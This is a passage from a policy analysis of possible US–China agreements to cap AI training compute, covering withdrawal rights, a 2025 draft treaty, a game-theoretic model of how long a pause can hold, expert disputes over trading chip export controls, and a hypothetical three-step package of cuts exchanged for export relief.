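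The agreements could start together and end separately, as most of the 1922 treaties could. The cap would then survive if the export agreement collapsed. But China would lose what Washington had promised it, so it would probably insist on a right to leave the cap as well.

### Withdrawal rights, reviews and stages

The Soviet Union reserved such a right in its 1991 statement on START. A similar right in a compute agreement would need to be triggered by an event that everyone could see. China would know within a day if the United States restored a licence requirement for a listed chip, but the two countries could argue for years about whether American policy had become "discriminatory".

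This protection would be weaker for compute than it was for missile defence, because a state that left a cap might train a forbidden model in weeks. A long notice period would help, but only if inspectors stayed until it ended.

Scheduled reviews would give each side a regular time to raise complaints, and so less reason to raise them between reviews. But the reviews could also become deadlines that reopen everything to bargaining. Long intervals between reviews are risky because a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same amount of compute can do 27 times as much after three years.

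A staged exchange, like the one in the Iran deal, limits how much either side can lose at once. It is weakest between steps and at the end, when a country that has received everything it was promised has less reason to keep complying.

### The 2025 draft as a worked case

Scher and colleagues put most of the technical disputes into one treaty of fifteen articles. Each country would accept the training limits and have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared data centres and register it with a new technical body. The country would also update the register every 90 days and announce any chip transfer 14 days in advance.

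Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Monitoring would be continuous and might combine inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research, so that better algorithms don't undermine the training limits. It covers research on better training methods for general models, ways to train across many small sites, more efficient chips and advances in making them. Inspectors could interview researchers, and the United States and China could place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop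 a quite different approach to AI.

Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If any country tried to build it, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

| Dispute | What the draft does | What it leaves open |
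|---|---|---|
| US controls on chips for China | Normally approves chip sales between members | Whether Congress would accept this |
| Chipmaking machines | Requires both American and Chinese consent for each sale | Whether China would ever get them |
| Better algorithms and chips | Restricts research on both | How far China may catch up in chipmaking |
| Military data centres | Applies the training limits, with less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites | What armed forces do with existing models |
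| Hacking | Suggests an early pledge not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI | Espionage and commercial theft |
| Taiwan | Suggests inspections like those at its nuclear sites | Arms sales and Taiwan's political status |
| Rare earths and tariffs | Has no article on either | Both disputes |

The draft would therefore end the dispute over chip sales that China has pressed in the AI talks, and turn the controls into a penalty for staying outside the agreement. Washington would keep its veto over chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build a chip industry with them, and leave. China might find this combination worse than it looks, since it could buy chips but the research limits would stop its engineers from learning to make better ones.

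The proposal for Taiwan is more practical. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, so Beijing would not have to sign anything with Taipei.

The draft starts with a very low limit, which reduces the need to bargain over later cuts but brings nearly every dispute into the first negotiation. Any further cuts would still need agreement. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Before then, either government could demand something in return for its approval.

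The withdrawal clause lets a country leave over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Agreement", with 12 months' notice. A tariff or an arms sale to Taiwan would presumably not qualify, but each country would decide that for itself. A departing country would also have to hand over or disable all its large clusters, but the United States or China would be unlikely to comply once it had decided to leave.

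Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently switch off the other's chips. That would discourage withdrawal, but it would also give each country a weapon to use in an unrelated crisis.

They also sketch a slower route, in which the two governments would begin with pledges and limited declarations, then tell each other about large training runs, and then test inspection methods before adopting the limits. This would give each government several more chances to add a condition.

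### Why a pause runs out of time

In Gan's model, growing hardware shortens the time the leader has to respond to a secret advance. The model also shows how monitoring costs could end a pause that both countries still want. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and hardware doubles every six months.

In the model, each country gets 2.5 points if both keep to the pause and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if the other side catches it in time, both race and it gets 1. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This equals the 2.5 points from keeping the agreement when q is about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would catch only about one attempt in three.

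As the leader's response time shrinks, keeping the same 32% chance requires more intensive and more costly monitoring. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5 points, the difference in value between pausing and racing. At the assumed price, adequate monitoring stays within that limit only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. That response time starts at 12 months and falls to 6.9 at month 18.9, after which the cost of adequate monitoring exceeds the limit.

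| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Hardware doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, instead of 13% | 8.0 |
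| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace | 2.5 |

The 25.5-month result assumes that matched safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. The 31.8-month result is the point where the pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies. All these results except the one for faster hardware keep the six-month doubling. They also assume the leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, however much hardware it had. If that time shrinks too, the main result falls to 12.4 months.

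Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the results depend heavily on them. The model takes several of its inputs from a scenario with much higher risks, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under those risks, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

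The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to linkage, because export relief would move China in that direction. If Washington sold more chips in return for a pause, the pause would become harder to sustain unless monitoring also became cheaper. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring would allow a pause to at least begin, even if the follower had as much compute as the leader.

### What a wider agenda would cost

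The two-month delay in the table is the time the leader needs to restart, so it doesn't measure the effect of slow diplomacy. But if the two countries paused first and negotiated everything else during the pause, each month of talks would use up one of the 18.9 months. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while New START took about one year.

Delay causes a different problem if the countries negotiate before setting any limits. The next table assumes that each year, each country's compute grows 3.3-fold, like the world's, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of what it was.

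| Extra negotiating time | A country's compute, relative to now | Compute needed for the same ability | Time to train a model that would take a year now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 58% | 116 days |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 33% | 37 days |
| 2 years | 10.9 times | 11% | 4 days |

Each extra year of waiting would therefore cut the warning of a forbidden run to about a tenth of what it was. Scher and colleagues add that waiting gives governments time to build secret data centres. It also increases the risk that someone trains a model that is dangerous just to run.

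A wider agenda causes this delay only if a narrower agreement was available sooner. If China would refuse any useful cap that left out chips, leaving them out saves no time. The two governments could reduce the harm from a delay by adopting a high temporary limit while they negotiated the rest. Washington and Moscow did this with their missile freeze in 1972, though they didn't reach a fuller agreement before the freeze expired.

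### The dispute over trading export controls

American and British specialists disagree about whether Washington should offer chip controls as part of a deal. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, would keep the controls separate from the AI talks. In those talks, experts would exchange methods of testing and securing models rather than negotiate, and each country would adopt what it found useful whatever the other did.

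MacCarthy and Schonander reject letting China have better chips in return for limits on its open models. They also oppose using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which makes their separation of the two issues more even-handed than a simple refusal to discuss chips. They say the 2024 Geneva meeting was disappointing partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation moved to politics and trade.

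MacCarthy and Schonander's approach suits an exchange about testing, since a country can benefit from a better test even if its rival ignores it. It suits a compute cap much less well, because few governments would stop a valuable training run without a promise that the other side would stop too. They allow that red lines might come later, once there is more trust, but this mostly postpones the problem of linkage rather than solving it.

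McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, but would tighten them at the same time. McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Beijing will not accept real limits while it expects to catch up. By McGuire's estimate, much tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China might then accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the United States.

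This is also linkage, even though the controls themselves would never be negotiated, because they are meant to change what China will sign. McGuire thinks it would be worse to relax the controls and hope that China behaved well, or to wait for a frightening accident. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban missile crisis, but governments can't count on a crisis ending that well.

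Gan's model gives this strategy only mixed support. A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware controls, adds only 1.3 months to the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's methods adds 2.9 months, which suggests that security at American laboratories might matter more than hardware controls.

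A weaker follower also gains less from a pause that preserves its weakness. If it expects 45% of the strategic control after a race instead of 50%, the pause holds only until month 10.8. At 40%, it holds only until month 2.9. Pressure might therefore lead China to sign an agreement that it would then have more reason to break. Beijing also responded to tighter American controls in 2025 by restricting rare earths rather than offering to limit its AI.

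The R Street Institute supports talks but opposes signing anything. Besides Japan's open exit from the naval treaty, it cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building an enormous weapons programme. That convention had no inspectors, but a serious compute cap would have many. The institute also says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Chips come fairly close because inspectors can count them, but inspectors cannot tell from the count what the chips are doing or how capable the resulting model is. The institute's objection is therefore much stronger against an unverified promise than against a cap with inspectors in the data centres.

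Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that export controls will stay valuable enough to trade. Smugglers get around them, and DeepSeek built competitive models by using its chips more efficiently. Chatham House would combine several kinds of restriction, including compute thresholds, limits on how people use models, and checks on who rents computing power.

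If the controls are losing value, Washington has a reason to trade them soon. But efficient algorithms weaken a compute cap too, and the controls still seem to matter. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year.

None of these specialists recommends exchanging chips for a lower compute cap. Most of those who want to keep the controls value them more than any promise China could make, while Chatham House thinks their value in a bargain will keep falling. Both views could change if inspectors showed that they could verify a cap.

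On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and have safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). These limits would rise as safeguards improved, whereas a government would deepen a compute cap by lowering it. Each step up would depend on evidence of safety, which is a substantive link. Export controls do not appear in either of the proposal's two main principles.

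The proposal still involves rivalry between states. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says countries have a growing security stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that believed this would want to know about its rival's chips before it let its own companies stop at a threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, is more dismissive and thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

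### A staged package in three steps

No government has proposed the following package. It exchanges three cuts for three kinds of export relief. Minerals and tariffs are left to the trade talks because they do not change the value of a compute cap. The limits, declarations and basic inspections apply equally to the United States and China.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one training run | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
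| What the United States adds | Permission for Chinese companies to rent more computing in declared data centres abroad | Newer chips equal to 500,000 H100s, in ten monthly batches | Yearly licences for parts and repairs for older chipmaking machines |
| What China adds | Records of what its companies rent | Location checks on the imported chips | Counts of the AI chips its factories make |
| What inspectors verify | Declared data centres and the identity of customers | Where the imported chips are, and the training at large sites | Factory output, and continuous monitoring of large sites |
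| Time 100,000 H100s would need to break the limit | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| What the United States can take back | The rental permission | Future batches, but not delivered chips | Future licences, but not chips already made |

Step 1 should last about a year, because the checks for step 2 don't exist yet. Ansari points out that current export controls assume governments can verify what happens to chips after a sale, but don't provide a way to do so. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these methods in about a year and that the methods could also help monitor international agreements. Export relief and a compute cap could therefore share much of their inspection system, which is a practical reason to negotiate them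 together.

The relief starts with the rental permission, which Washington could withdraw most easily. The chips in step 2 would be a lasting concession, but 500,000 H100s would add about 11% to China's estimated stock today. If that stock grew at the world's rate, they would make up only about 3% of it a year later. Delivering the chips in monthly batches would also limit the loss from a violation. If inspectors found a forbidden run after four batches, China would have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s and would not get the other 300,000.

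The last step uses yearly licences so that China always has something to lose by cheating. A one-time delivery of new machines would be more attractive to Beijing, but it would leave Washington with little to withhold afterwards. The Dutch government would have to agree, since many of the older machines came from ASML. Before the limit fell to 10^25, the United States and China would also need continuous monitoring at each other's large sites, because a monthly inspection could easily miss a run that takes 2.3 days.

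Suppose that Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan four months into step 2, and China suspends the talks. The agreement should already specify what happens next. The 10^26 limit and the inspections would continue, the chips would keep arriving as long as inspectors had access, and step 3 would be delayed. China could cancel meetings in protest, as it did in 2022, without losing anything. If it sent the inspectors home, it would automatically lose the next batch of chips.

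China needs protection against the reverse case. If the United States stopped supplying the chips over a trade dispute, and inspectors had found no violation, both countries would return to the 10^27 limit but keep the inspections. China would regain some freedom to train, and the United States would still know how China used it. Neither government would have to choose between accepting the broken promise and leaving the whole agreement.

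These rules would probably survive a dispute over an arms sale or a tariff, but not a blockade of Taiwan. No American president could keep sending advanced chips to China during a blockade, and both countries would probably expel the inspectors. Most of the package would end quickly, but each side would still know where the other's largest data centres are, which might help it plan an attack. Either government might therefore object to step 1, even though it requires the smallest cut.

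Congress could stop step 2 by banning chip sales, even if China had kept every promise. Chatham House notes that a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026. China might therefore ask for congressional approval of step 2 before it accepted step 1, which would bring back the main weakness of companion agreements.

A short interruption would do little harm. If both countries kept to 10^26 FLOP for an extra six months, better algorithms would let them train models that had previously needed about 1.7 times as much compute. A two-year delay would raise that factor to nine, undoing almost all of step 2's tenfold cut.
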